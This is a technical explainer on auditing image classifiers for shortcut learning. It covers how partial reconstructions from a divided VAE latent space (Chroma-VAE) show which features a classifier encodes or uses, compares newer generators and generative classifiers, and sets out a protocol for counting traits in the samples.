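# Using partial reconstructions to find which features a classifier uses or ignores, and what looking at them can prove

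## What the audit asks, and the ideas it rests on

A partial reconstruction is an image that a neural network generates from an internal code. Part of the code comes from a real photograph, and the rest is random numbers. An auditor can generate many such images from one photograph and compare them to try to work out which features an image classifier uses and which it ignores. Auditors need to check this because a classifier can give the right answer for a reason nobody intended.

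Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) set this up deliberately in *Chroma-VAE*. They trained a network to decide whether the person in a celebrity photograph is blond, after pasting a ten-by-ten-pixel blue square onto 90% of the blond faces. The network could then rely on either the hair or the square. Accuracy on test photographs prepared in the same way doesn't show which one it uses, because both rules score well on them. The ordinary classifier was 99.8% accurate on a test set where every blond face had the square, and 90.9% accurate with all the squares removed. When they put the square on the non-blond faces instead, accuracy fell to 4.5%.

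So the network had mostly learned to find the square. The middle figure alone would have been falsely reassuring, because if most people in a test set are not blond, a classifier that answers "not blond" whenever there is no square will be right most of the time.

The auditor wants to know which visible features the output depends on, and whether it should depend on them. In the blond experiment, the experimenters found out with a new test set, which was easy to build because they had pasted the square themselves. Yang and colleagues suggested partial reconstructions as another method. In one sentence of an appendix on societal impact, they write that the images can help with "identifying if shortcut learning is occurring in the first place". They never tried this on a shortcut they did not already know about. Their paper is mainly about training a classifier that avoids shortcuts, and they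 use the images to confirm that a known shortcut has ended up in the intended part of the code. Later papers take similar approaches. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023), a human judge looks through a few dimensions of a generative model's code, and *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) uses images reconstructed from trained classifiers to look for planted shortcuts.

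### How a classifier comes to rely on a shortcut

An image classifier is a function with adjustable parameters that turns an image into a probability for each label. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over a set of labelled examples. For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label, so it is large when the classifier is confident in a wrong label. This loss does not require the classifier to use hair, so training can favour any feature that lowers the average.

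In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons as a toy example of the problem. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules classify these images correctly: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and location. All three also work well on new images from the same source, so testing on such images cannot show which rule the network learned. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the objects around, the network did no better than random guessing, so it had learned location. They note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut because of how it is built. Which rule counts as the intended one is, they write, "in the eye of the beholder", and the training data do not determine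 it.

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not under the conditions where the classifier has to work. A *core feature* is one the task is meant to depend on. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that the field still has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut, and the proposed definitions differ materially. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) requires that, in training, the spurious feature carry information about the label that the core feature lacks, and that in deployment it carry none.

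The stricter definition suits ColoredMNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits in red or green where the task is to separate 0–4 from 5–9. The experimenters flip a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that uses digit shape can be right only about 75% of the time, while colour matches the label 90% of the time in training. The definition suits the blue square less well. If hair colour determines the label, the square adds no information for a classifier that can already detect hair colour, yet the network used the square. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) concentrates on cases like this, where the core feature is perfectly informative but harder to learn. An auditor needs the looser definition because it covers both cases.

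Once somebody suspects a particular shortcut, two measurements can expose it. The first is accuracy on a *shifted test set*, where the shortcut no longer predicts the label or predicts the opposite label, like the faces with the square on the wrong people. The second is *worst-group accuracy*, the classifier's accuracy on the group of examples where it does worst. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made one group for each combination of label and suspect attribute. They used CelebA, the same celebrity faces as the blue-square experiment, with hair colour as the label and gender as the suspect attribute. A standard network averaged 94.8% accuracy on the test images but only 41.1% in its worst group. The smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples, and a group that small has little effect on an average.

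*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) treats the gap between worst-group and average error as a measure of how far a model relies on the shortcut. That seems to read a little too much into the gap, because a group with few examples could have high error for more than one reason. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group, but generalised badly to new images from the worst group. Both measurements also require someone to label or change the suspect attribute, so they are not much use to an auditor who doesn't yet have an attribute in mind.

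### Codes, and images made from codes

Inside a network an image becomes a list of numbers. This is its latent code, and the space of all such codes is the *latent space*. An *encoder* turns an image into a code and a *decoder* turns a code back into an image, so anyone with a good decoder can look at what a code contains. The *variational autoencoder*, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), trains the two together. For each image $x$ its encoder gives a small cloud of plausible codes $z$, described by a mean and a spread for every coordinate. Training maximises the right-hand side of

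$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $q(z|x)$ is the cloud. The first term is high when the decoder, given a code from the cloud, reproduces the image well. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a penalty for clouds that lie far from a fixed reference distribution $p(z)$, usually a standard bell curve in every coordinate. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) gives the usual name for the whole expression, the *evidence lower bound*: it can never exceed the log-probability that the model assigns to the image.

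The penalty pulls the codes of real images towards the bell curve, so the decoder can also make images from codes drawn at random from that curve, as *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (2025) explains. Partial reconstructions depend on this, because the auditor keeps only part of an image's code and fills in the rest with random draws.

Yang and colleagues divided the coordinates of the code into two groups, or *latent subspaces*. The classifier reads only the first, $z_1$, while the decoder uses both $z_1$ and the rest, $z_2$. The auditor keeps the $z_1$ of one photograph and decodes it several times, each time with new random values for $z_2$. A *constant trait* is a visible property that all the decoded images share with the photograph. A *varying trait* changes from one image to the next. In the blond experiment, the square was a constant trait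 when Yang and colleagues kept $z_1$ and a varying trait when they kept $z_2$.

Having to reconstruct the whole face does not stop a VAE-based classifier from relying on the square. An ordinary VAE with a classifier attached to its full code scored 4.7% on the reversed-square test, hardly better than the plain network. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that generative classifiers using diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, perform better on shifted data. The audit uses the VAE to examine a code, and adding it does not make the classifier safer.

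### Two meanings of "invariant"

The appendix sentence on partial reconstructions recommends looking for traits that are "invariant in each latent subspace". "Invariant" is an unfortunate word choice because it has two opposite senses here.

If we keep $z_1$ and find the square in every sample, we might call the square invariant, meaning that it stays the same. This implies that $z_1$ holds the square, unless the decoder would have drawn it anyway, as it draws a nose on every face. But machine-learning researchers more often call a *representation* invariant. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) defines a representation $z$ as invariant to a nuisance $n$ when the mutual information $I(z;n)$ is zero, so that knowing $z$ gives no information about $n$. In this sense, if $z_1$ holds the square, then $z_1$ is *not* invariant to the square.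 *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) adds that invariants should be "uninformative, not constant". A code that is invariant to colour may differ greatly from image to image, as long as the differences reveal nothing about colour.

Yang and colleagues use "color-invariant" in two conflicting senses in their ColoredMNIST results. In the main discussion, they first apply it to the samples that keep $z_1$. According to the figure caption, these samples preserve the original's colour but lose the digit, while the samples that keep $z_2$ preserve the digit and come out red or green. "Color-invariant" therefore means here that the colour stays the same. A few paragraphs later, and again in the appendix, they apply the label to the samples whose colour changes. The images are sound, and the conclusion that colour is mostly in $z_1$ still holds.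 But a reader who saw only the first passage and took the term in its usual technical sense would wrongly conclude that $z_1$ had discarded colour, and would pass a classifier that depends on colour.

It is safer to call traits constant or varying and to keep "invariant" for representations and classifiers. The zero-information definition still needs care when applied to shortcuts. Achille and Soatto use it for nuisances that are statistically independent of the label, whereas a shortcut is by definition statistically dependent on the label in the training data. Most blond faces there have a square, so any code that records hair colour also gives some information about squares, even if the square itself has been removed. A more useful test for a shortcut is whether the code stays the same when only that trait changes in the image. Achille and Soatto give a version of this test for deterministic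 representations and transformations such as rotation: $f(g \cdot x) = f(x)$, where $g$ is the transformation.

In a third use, *Large Learning Rates* also calls core features "invariant features" because their distribution given the label is the same in training and testing.

### Encoded, used, and a shortcut

Suppose the square appears in every sample that keeps $z_1$. One might conclude that $z_1$ encodes the square, that the classifier's output depends on the square, or that the square is a shortcut. Each conclusion needs more evidence than the one before, and the images are direct evidence only for the first.

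Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, distinguish between encoding a property and using it. A representation encodes a property if the two share mutual information. A classifier uses the property if intervening to change the property's value changes the distribution of outputs. They prove with a short example that a classifier may not use a property that its representation encodes. In the example, the representation consists of two independent numbers, $M$ and $Z$, and the classifier outputs the sign of $Z$. Anyone can read $M$ off the representation perfectly, but changing $M$ never affects the output.

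A divided VAE can easily end up in this position. The decoder also uses $z_1$, so training may store information there that helps reconstruct a face but that the classifier ignores.

Experiments on other networks have found the same gap between what a network encodes and what it uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that sentence representations can encode linguistic properties the task does not need. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, a linear classifier could read the count from the objects' tokens, but swapping those tokens for others had little effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the count was barely readable, but swapping the tokens could change the prediction. Hu, Jiang and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), cite a parallel from human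 vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from many brain areas but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. They propose changing or removing the information to see whether behaviour changes, as *Amnesic Probing* (2020) had already done for language models.

The claim that a classifier *ignores* a trait looks easier to prove. The classifier sees only $z_1$, so it is enough to show that $z_1$ carries no information about the trait, but this is hard to show. Su and Zhang also prove that a representation can encode a property that nobody can usefully read from it. Their example is a code that stores only the square of a number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The code keeps the number's size but loses its sign, and the best guess at the number is no better than always guessing zero. So a trait that a particular decoder fails to draw may still be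 in $z_1$, in a form that the classifier can use.

Whether a feature the classifier uses is a shortcut depends on the task. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, point out that breast cancer is more common in women, so a model that takes sex into account may be doing what it should. They count an attribute's influence as a shortcut when it makes the model less fair without considerably improving performance, and leave the user to decide what "considerably" means.

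They then separated the three claims on real medical images. Networks they had trained only to find disease in chest X-rays also encoded the patient's age. A new output layer on top of the frozen network for effusion (fluid around the lungs) estimated age with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 for always guessing the mean and 6.4 for a network trained on age from the start. To test whether this mattered, they trained 125 versions of the effusion model with more or less age information in them and checked whether unfairness between age groups rose and fell with it. The link was weak. It became much stronger when they selected the training data so that age and disease went together, and it disappeared when they balanced the two. Among models that encoded age about equally well, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life after training on the balanced data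 and by 47% after training on the biased data, so an auditor who measured only the encoding could not have told the two groups apart.

The last case Brown and colleagues examined was a skin-condition model that was considerably less sensitive to acne in older people. When they varied the amount of age information, fairness did not change systematically, so they concluded that the disparity did not appear to come from shortcut learning. This was despite the model encoding age strongly and acne patients in the training data being on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients.

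## Training a model with a divided latent space and generating the samples

Chroma-VAE consists of an encoder, a decoder and a classifier that reads only $z_1$. Yang and colleagues named it after chromatography, a laboratory technique for separating the components of a mixture.

### One code and two losses

Before training, the experimenter decides which coordinates belong to $z_1$ and which to $z_2$. This splits the mean code $\mu(x)$ of an image $x$ into $\mu(x)_1$, which goes to the classifier, and $\mu(x)_2$. Training then adjusts all three networks at once to minimise

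$$\mathcal{L} \;=\; -\sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\,\mathrm{ELBO}(x) \;+\; \lambda \,\log p\big(y \mid \mu(x)_1\big)\Big]$$

$\mathrm{ELBO}(x)$ is the evidence lower bound of an ordinary VAE, which consists of a reconstruction term and the Kullback–Leibler penalty. The other term is the log-probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. An image has thousands of pixels and only one label, so without the multiplier $\lambda$ the reconstruction term would be far larger than the classification term.

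Each training step computes the gradient (how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss) and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. The classification term depends on the code only through $z_1$, while the reconstruction term depends on both halves, so $z_1$ has to be useful to both the classifier and the decoder, and $z_2$ only to the decoder. But in the face experiments, the same four convolutional layers feed both halves of the code, so the classification term also shapes the visual features from which the encoder computes $z_2$.

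With this loss, $z_2$ can store the square as well. The Kullback–Leibler penalty discourages this, since storing a fact twice adds more to the penalty than storing it once, but does not rule it out. The decoder may then rely on the random $z_2$ over the real $z_1$, so that the square appears in some samples and not others even though the classifier uses it, which can mislead an auditor. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, describes several related methods that split a latent space. One adds a mutual-information criterion to make the two parts encode different information, and another starts with a part that already encodes the shortcut perfectly.

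After the first stage, Yang and colleagues freeze the encoder, compute $\mu(x)_2$ for every training image, and train a new classifier, the $z_2$-classifier, on those vectors with the usual cross-entropy loss. This classifier can be very simple because its input is a short vector. On ColoredMNIST, the best one was a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new code the most common label among the training codes closest to it. Yang and colleagues also suggest decoding partial reconstructions that keep $z_2$ and training an ordinary image classifier on those.

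Yang and colleagues want the $z_2$-classifier to make predictions and have no further use for the $z_1$-classifier. An auditor is interested in the $z_1$-classifier and uses the $z_2$-classifier to find out how much information about the label stayed outside $z_1$.

### Generating the samples

There are two sampling formulas, one for each half that the auditor might keep:

$$\tilde{x}_1 \sim D\big(\,[\,\mu(x)_1,\; \varepsilon\,]\,\big), \qquad \tilde{x}_2 \sim D\big(\,[\,\varepsilon,\; \mu(x)_2\,]\,\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

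$D$ is the decoder, and $\varepsilon$ contains a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution for each replaced coordinate. In the face experiments, the code had 128 coordinates, of which each sample kept 64 and replaced 64. The kept half is the vector that the classifier reads, and it is the same in every sample. The decoder outputs a mean and a spread for each pixel, and an auditor can display the means to avoid adding speckle unrelated to the code.

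Random noise works well only if real codes follow the bell curve, and the Kullback–Leibler penalty makes this only approximately true. An auditor could instead fit a distribution to the real codes and draw from that. *Two-step counterfactual generation for OOD examples* (2023) separates latent features into a part that helps to tell the classes apart and a part that doesn't, and fits a Gaussian mixture (a sum of several bell curves) to each. Draws from these mixtures should be closer than random noise to the codes the decoder was trained on.

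The replacement can also come from another real photograph. Yang and colleagues mention this recombination only as something a maker of fake portraits might do, but it is useful for an audit because both halves are codes that the encoder produces from real photographs, and the auditor can look at the donor photograph to see which traits came from it. The two halves may still form a pair that never occurs in real data. Noise and fitted mixtures have the same problem if they ignore the dependence between the halves.

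Taking donors only from the photograph's own class makes the pairings more plausible, but it can produce a false result. Suppose the photograph shows a blond person with the blue square, and all the donors are blond. When Yang and colleagues kept $z_2$, the samples reproduced the person's blond hair, so $z_2$ holds hair colour. Almost every sample made with a blond donor would therefore have blond hair, and hair colour would seem to come from $z_1$ even though the donors supplied it. When they kept $z_1$ and used noise for $z_2$, the samples had varied hair colours. Donors from the same class seem more useful for checking whether an odd-looking sample comes from an implausible pairing.

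### Why the shortcut should end up in $z_1$

Yang and colleagues expect the shortcut in $z_1$ because it predicts the label using the least information about the image. The classification term favours storing information about the label in $z_1$, but room there is limited and the Kullback–Leibler penalty discourages storing more than necessary. The presence of the blue square can be stored as a single yes or no, since the square always looks the same and sits in the same place. Hair takes more information to describe because it varies in shape, shade and lighting.

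They give two pieces of evidence for this. First, they trained an ordinary classifier on the faces with squares, froze it, and trained a separate decoder to reproduce each photograph from one of the classifier's hidden layers. The decoder reproduced the square sharply but the faces poorly, and the faces with a square came out nearly identical. Second, they made heat maps for classifiers whose narrowest layer had 4, 32 or 128 units, using Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to mark the image regions that contribute most to an output. The narrower the layer, the more the heat map concentrated on the square.

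This supports the hypothesis for one shortcut, which they had designed to need few bits. They did not measure how many bits the square and the hair each needed, so for other shortcuts the argument remains a plausible extrapolation. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) starts from a related hypothesis, that shortcuts occupy the latent dimensions most strongly correlated with the label. Correlation alone would not obviously predict the blue-square result, since only 90% of blond faces had a square while all of them had blond hair, so the number of bits must matter too.

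Nothing in the loss distinguishes a shortcut from a core feature, so if the core feature is easier to predict the label from, it should end up in $z_1$. Something close to this happened in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023), which trained an autoencoder on the outputs of existing image networks, using an upsampled version of the data. The part of the code linked to the label held mostly core features, presumably because the upsampling had weakened the connection between shortcut and label. Conversely, Yang and colleagues report that Chroma-VAE works better when the shortcut predicts the label more strongly. In some of their benchmarks, they removed every training example in which the shortcut and label didn't match.

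The argument is weakest for shortcuts that carry a lot of information. Yang and colleagues give the example of the backgrounds in Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs in which a land or water background is a shortcut for the bird's type. *Shortcut Invariance* argues more broadly that core and spurious features are rarely separable, and that methods that split them fail when the shortcut has many dimensions or is entangled with the content of the image.

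Yet *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* found the Waterbirds background in an ordinary VAE, and reports that across its experiments a human judge had to review only the three top-ranked latent dimensions. This is possibly because encoding a whole background takes many bits, but encoding whether it is land or water takes few. In a divided VAE, $z_1$ could then hold "land or water", which predicts the label, and $z_2$ could hold the waves and trees. That would be a problem for Yang and colleagues, because their $z_2$-classifier could still infer the shortcut from the trees. An auditor who keeps $z_1$ and resamples $z_2$ might still see land or water stay constant, provided that the random trees do not change it.

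### Choosing the dimensions, the share and beta

The experimenter must choose the number of coordinates in the code, the share of them that goes to $z_1$, and the weight of the Kullback–Leibler penalty. Yang and colleagues recommend first choosing a total large enough for the full code to give good reconstructions, and then a share at which $z_1$ holds the shortcut but not the core feature.

One example is a green 6 from ColoredMNIST, decoded from models with 8, 16 and 32 latent coordinates, of which $z_1$ had a quarter, half or three quarters. Models with too few coordinates reconstructed the image poorly. With enough coordinates, giving $z_1$ a small share put colour in $z_1$ and left the shape of the digit in $z_2$. As the share grew, $z_1$ came to hold both colour and digit, so the samples that kept $z_1$ looked more like the original and those that kept $z_2$ looked less like it. The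 best setting was 32 coordinates, with 8 for $z_1$ and 24 for $z_2$.

They conclude that giving $z_1$ a small share of the coordinates typically works well, but they did so only on ColoredMNIST. They gave it half of the 128 coordinates for the faces and the chest X-rays, and half of the 8 coordinates for a benchmark that joins digits to pictures of clothing.

Choosing the split automatically may still produce a wide $z_1$. *Two-step counterfactual generation* considers a loss that rewards one part of the code for predicting the label and the other part for failing to predict it. It points out that such a loss tends to move most features into the predictive part, since each added feature tends to reduce uncertainty about the label.

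The weight on the Kullback–Leibler penalty, $\beta$, is 1 in a standard VAE. A $\beta$-VAE uses a larger value to push the coordinates towards independence, so that each might come to represent a separate property. One might expect this to help separate colour from digit, but on ColoredMNIST it made the $z_2$-classifier worse:

| $\beta$ | Accuracy on ordinary test set (%) | Accuracy on shifted test set (%) |
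|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72.9 | 71.2 |
| 1 | 72.5 | 72.4 |
| 5 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| 10 | 63.1 | 62.8 |
| 100 | 50.6 | 49.4 |

A classifier that uses only the digit can reach 75% accuracy, and guessing gives about 50%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a larger $\beta$ fails because colour and digit both predict the label and therefore predict each other, so no code can make them independent. They do depend on each other, since the way the dataset was built implies that colour and digit group agree in about 70% of training images.

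But the results fit a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that the larger $\beta$ penalised information in $z_2$ so heavily that $z_2$ lost the digit. We would then expect accuracy to fall on both test sets, and it does. If the larger $\beta$ had instead left colour mixed into $z_2$, the classifier should have done better on the ordinary test set, where colour is 90% reliable, than on the shifted one, where colour is misleading. If every trait varies in such a model's samples, an auditor can conclude only that $z_2$ is nearly empty.

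#### Tuning by eye

Yang and colleagues point out that an experimenter who knows the shortcut in advance can set the share by using partial reconstructions to check that the shortcut is in $z_1$. Elsewhere they present partial reconstructions as visual confirmation that the model has isolated the shortcut. Each use is reasonable, but images used to choose the share cannot also confirm that the model has isolated the shortcut. If somebody tries three shares and keeps the one where colour stays constant and the digit varies, the images will show that pattern because they were selected for it.

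Changing the share of coordinates in $z_1$ means training the model again, so each share gives a different $z_1$-classifier. On ColoredMNIST, the classifier with a quarter of the coordinates uses a code that holds mostly colour, while the one with three quarters uses a code that also holds the digit. If an auditor tunes the share until the images are easy to interpret, they have selected a classifier for being interpretable, and the finding may not apply to the classifier that somebody intends to deploy.

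To avoid this, the auditor can choose the dimensions and the share by criteria that don't mention the suspected trait, such as reconstruction quality and average accuracy, and then publish the images for every share tried. Yang and colleagues report that average accuracy is typically good enough for tuning. Some of their evidence also doesn't depend on judging images by eye, such as the accuracy of both classifiers on shifted data and how far each coordinate moves when they flip an image's colour. If the shortcut is unknown, the auditor can't tune by eye, because nobody knows what the right images would look like.

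### Replacing the VAE with a newer generator

The decoder limits the quality of the images. Yang and colleagues list their reliance on VAEs as a limitation because VAEs model many natural images poorly, and they suggest using stronger generators such as diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. Its latent code is a noisy version of the image at some intermediate step. No coordinates in that code are set aside for a classifier, so there is no obvious $z_1$ and $z_2$.

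Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models*, found another way to remove part of such a code. Their method, CLARID, works with a diffusion model that receives a class label as an input, and leaves the model as it is. It runs the denoising process backwards from a real photograph to an intermediate step $t_e$, which gives a noisy code $x_{t_e}$. It then looks for the directions in which a small change to the code most alters the model's internal features while the label stays fixed. These are the leading right singular vectors of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the code. Xu and colleagues call them extraneous directions, on the grounds that moving along them changes the picture without changing its class. CLARID removes the first $k$ of them by projection,

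$$\tilde{x}_{t_e} = \big(I - V_k V_k^{\top}\big)\, x_{t_e},$$

where the columns of $V_k$ are the directions, and runs the denoising forwards again, with the same label, to get a "canonical sample". For a photograph of an angler holding a tench, this keeps the fish and removes much of the rest.

Xu and colleagues choose the method's two settings, $t_e$ and $k$, without looking for a particular trait. If $t_e$ is too early in the noising process, the sample hardly differs from the photograph, and if it is too late, the label can no longer steer the result. To choose it, they generate images with the label switched on only from $t_e$ onwards, check how often existing classifiers recognise the intended class, and pick the point where this accuracy levels off. For $k$, which they choose separately for each image, they compute the share of the total change in the features that the first $k$ directions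 account for, and pick the point where the curve of this share against $k$ bends. The choices sometimes go wrong and leave visible artefacts, and finding the singular vectors takes a lot of computation.

To test whether canonical samples keep what matters, the researchers used them to help train a standard image network, ResNet-50. On test images with shuffled backgrounds, it was 83.6% accurate, compared with 81.1% for the same network trained normally. On the original images, the two were almost equal, at 96.3% and 96.0%. Part of the gain on shuffled backgrounds came from the training scheme, since the same scheme with ordinary diffusion samples reached 82.6%.

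CLARID gives sharper images than a VAE, but unlike partial reconstructions, its images don't depend on the classifier being audited. Its generator receives the label throughout, so the canonical sample shows what the generator associates with "tench". The method would remove the angler because anglers vary a good deal from photograph to photograph, even though a classifier might well rely on him. His absence from the canonical sample is therefore not evidence that any classifier ignores him. To replace the VAE in an audit, a diffusion model would have to take the audited classifier's code as an input.

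### Whether generative classifiers avoid shortcuts

A classifier built on a good generator would need less auditing if it avoided shortcuts altogether. Yang and colleagues conclude that generative models alone are not enough to prevent shortcut learning. Li, Kumar and Pathak conclude nearly the opposite in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, though the two groups are partly discussing different designs.

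The VAE classifiers described so far are *hybrids*, which model the images, $p(x)$, and predict the label separately, $p(y \mid x)$. The label predictor still has the ordinary classification loss and can use the easiest feature available. Li, Kumar and Pathak use *class-conditional* models, which learn $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of an image given its label. To classify an image, such a model computes this probability for each label, and Bayes' rule converts the results into a prediction. Diffusion models cannot compute this probability exactly, so the classifier adds noise to the image, has the model predict the noise once for each label, and picks the label that gives the smallest error. For two-class images, they repeat this with 100 different noise samples.

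They argue that an ordinary classifier stops learning once it can use the shortcut to classify most of the training data confidently, because the loss on those examples is then close to zero. A model of $p(x \mid y)$ has to account for the whole image, so it keeps learning. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 32.2% for an ordinary network to 79.4%. On CelebA, with gender as the shortcut, it rose from 50.5% to 69.4%, although an ordinary network with balanced classes reached 68.9%.

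The two papers' findings on hybrids are consistent. Li, Kumar and Pathak added $p(x)$ to the training objective of a text classifier for CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Worst-group accuracy was 35.4% with $p(x)$ and 35.7% without it, while a model of $p(x \mid y)$ with the same architecture reached 61.4%.

They differ on class-conditional models. Yang and colleagues tried one on the blue-square data, and it classified only 4.0% of the reversed-square test images correctly. A weak generator may be partly responsible, but the data probably are too. In the training set, squares were common on blond faces and never appeared on non-blond ones, so an accurate model of non-blond faces gives almost no probability to a face with a square. Bayes' rule then makes "blond" the more probable class for any face with a square, whatever its hair colour, and a better generator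 would not change this. In the ordinary CelebA task, by contrast, blond men are rare but do occur, so a generator can learn to model them.

Li, Kumar and Pathak show that the advantage of generative classifiers depends on the data. In a simulation, they compared logistic regression, which models the label directly, with linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class. When the core feature had a standard deviation of 0.15, the generative method gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When they raised the standard deviation to 0.6, the generative method did worse on both ordinary and shifted data. They infer that generative classifiers favour the feature that goes most consistently with the label. On ColoredMNIST that feature is colour, so if they are right, a generative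 classifier would take the shortcut there.

In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) object that this simulation mixes the effect of the objective with that of the fitting procedure. Linear discriminant analysis has an exact solution that suits bell-shaped data, whereas logistic regression has to approach its solution step by step. They repeated the comparison with two small neural networks of similar size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters) and the same training procedure. The generative network had the lower worst-group accuracy, and its performance fell to nearly random as they added irrelevant noise dimensions.

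They found the same pattern in text. They rewrote film reviews so that positive ones were mostly in Gen Z slang and negative ones mostly in Shakespearean English. When 90% of the reviews followed this rule, a generative classifier based on GPT-2 and a conventional one based on BERT were both about 90% accurate overall. In the group of reviews where each did worst, the generative classifier was almost never right and the conventional one was right about 27% of the time.

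The two papers disagree most on CivilComments, which both use. Li, Kumar and Pathak got high worst-group accuracy when they placed the label before the text, which makes the model learn $p(x \mid y)$, and low accuracy when they placed it after. Kasa and colleagues got the reverse, with 0.0% for their smallest label-first model and 53 to 54% for larger label-last ones. Model size alone is unlikely to explain this. Li, Kumar and Pathak's label-first classifier had 42 million parameters, and Kasa and colleagues found that theirs did worse than BERT at every size they tried, from about 3 million to 120 million. The papers also differ in how they selected the final version of each model. Li, Kumar and Pathak used accuracy averaged over the two classes, while Kasa and colleagues used a score that gives the larger class more weight, which could hurt rare groups. Neither paper reports CivilComments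 results under the other's selection rule, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

For images, the kind of generator seems to matter too. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) tested classifiers built on autoregressive image models, which generate a picture from coarse to fine, in *Your VAR Model Is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*. When tested on sketches instead of photographs, a diffusion classifier was right 53.7% of the time, better than all but one of the conventional networks, while their best autoregressive classifier was right 34.0% of the time. They suspect that the diffusion classifier's robustness comes from training on denoising and not from the generative objective itself. This is only indirect evidence about shortcuts, because a change from photographs to sketches is not a planted shortcut.

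Li, Kumar and Pathak propose auditing a class-conditional classifier by using it to generate images for each label. They generated faces from the same starting noise at successive stages of training. Blond men became more likely over time, which they take as a sign that the model was associating hair colour less closely with gender. They caution that generating a feature is "sufficient but not necessary" to show that the classifier uses it.

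Even "sufficient" looks too strong, because of a construction in the same appendix. Suppose we mix the model's image distribution for each label with a second distribution that is the same for all labels. If the labels are equally common, the second distribution cancels out when the classifier compares labels, so its predictions don't change. But if the second distribution dominates the mixture and consists of images of people in hats, nearly every sample will show a hat, even though the classifier never uses hats.

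## Reading the samples: what stays constant and what varies

A trait that stays constant across partial reconstructions may, like the hats, be something the generator adds to nearly everyone it draws. The auditor therefore also has to know how often the trait appears when the original photograph lacks it. Yang and colleagues don't give a procedure for this, so the auditor has to decide which photographs to start from, how to score the samples, and what to compare the counts with.

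### From photographs to counts

The originals should cover every combination of label and suspected trait. For the blue square, that means blond and non-blond people, each with and without a square. Suppose an auditor starts only from blond people with the square, keeps $z_1$, and finds a square in every sample. $z_1$ may contain the square, or it may contain only "blond" and the decoder adds a square because most blond faces in the training set had one. Starting from a blond person without a square helps distinguish these explanations, because if $z_1$ contains only "blond", most of that person's samples should have squares too.

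Choosing photographs at random can miss rare combinations. According to *ExMap* (2024), the CelebA test set has 180 blond men among 19,962 images, so 100 random faces would include fewer than one on average. Other combinations don't exist in the data. No non-blond face in the training data had a square, so the auditor would have to paste one on. Because the encoder wasn't trained on such pictures, the auditor should first check that an ordinary reconstruction, with both halves of the code kept, shows the square.

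A grid is a convenient layout for the samples. *CLEAR* (2025), which separates the content of an image from its style, uses a grid where each row shares a content code and each column shares a style code. An auditor can similarly take $z_1$ from a different photograph for each row and $z_2$ from a different photograph for each column. Traits held in $z_1$ then stay the same along a row, and traits held in $z_2$ stay the same down a column. If the auditor uses random noise instead of a second set of photographs, they need two grids, one that keeps $z_1$ from the photographs and one that keeps $z_2$.

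Researchers still often judge such images by eye. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) replaces one factor in a source image's code, such as wall colour, with the same factor from a target image, and checks that the wall changes and the rest of the scene does not. The paper calls the result qualitative evidence, which seems right for a few chosen pairs. To support a claim about a classifier, researchers need to count how often a feature stays constant or varies across the samples.

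The person counting should see one sample at a time, in random order, without the original next to it and without knowing which half of the code the auditor kept. Otherwise they can easily see a faint square just because they expect one. Hiding the original matters most, because in the face experiments, samples that keep $z_2$ look so much like the original that someone who saw both would soon guess which half the auditor had kept.

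Each trait also needs a rule for doubtful cases. A blue square is easy to recognise, but hair colour can be hard to judge. *SpurLens* (2025) asked a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, whether people in CelebA were blond, and in many of the cases where its answer differed from the dataset's label, the colour was ambiguous even to humans. If people disagree about the photographs, they will disagree more about blurry samples made from them. It seems best to have at least two raters, allow "can't tell" as an answer, and have the same people score the originals, so that a mistake in the dataset's labels isn't mistaken for a change between original and sample.

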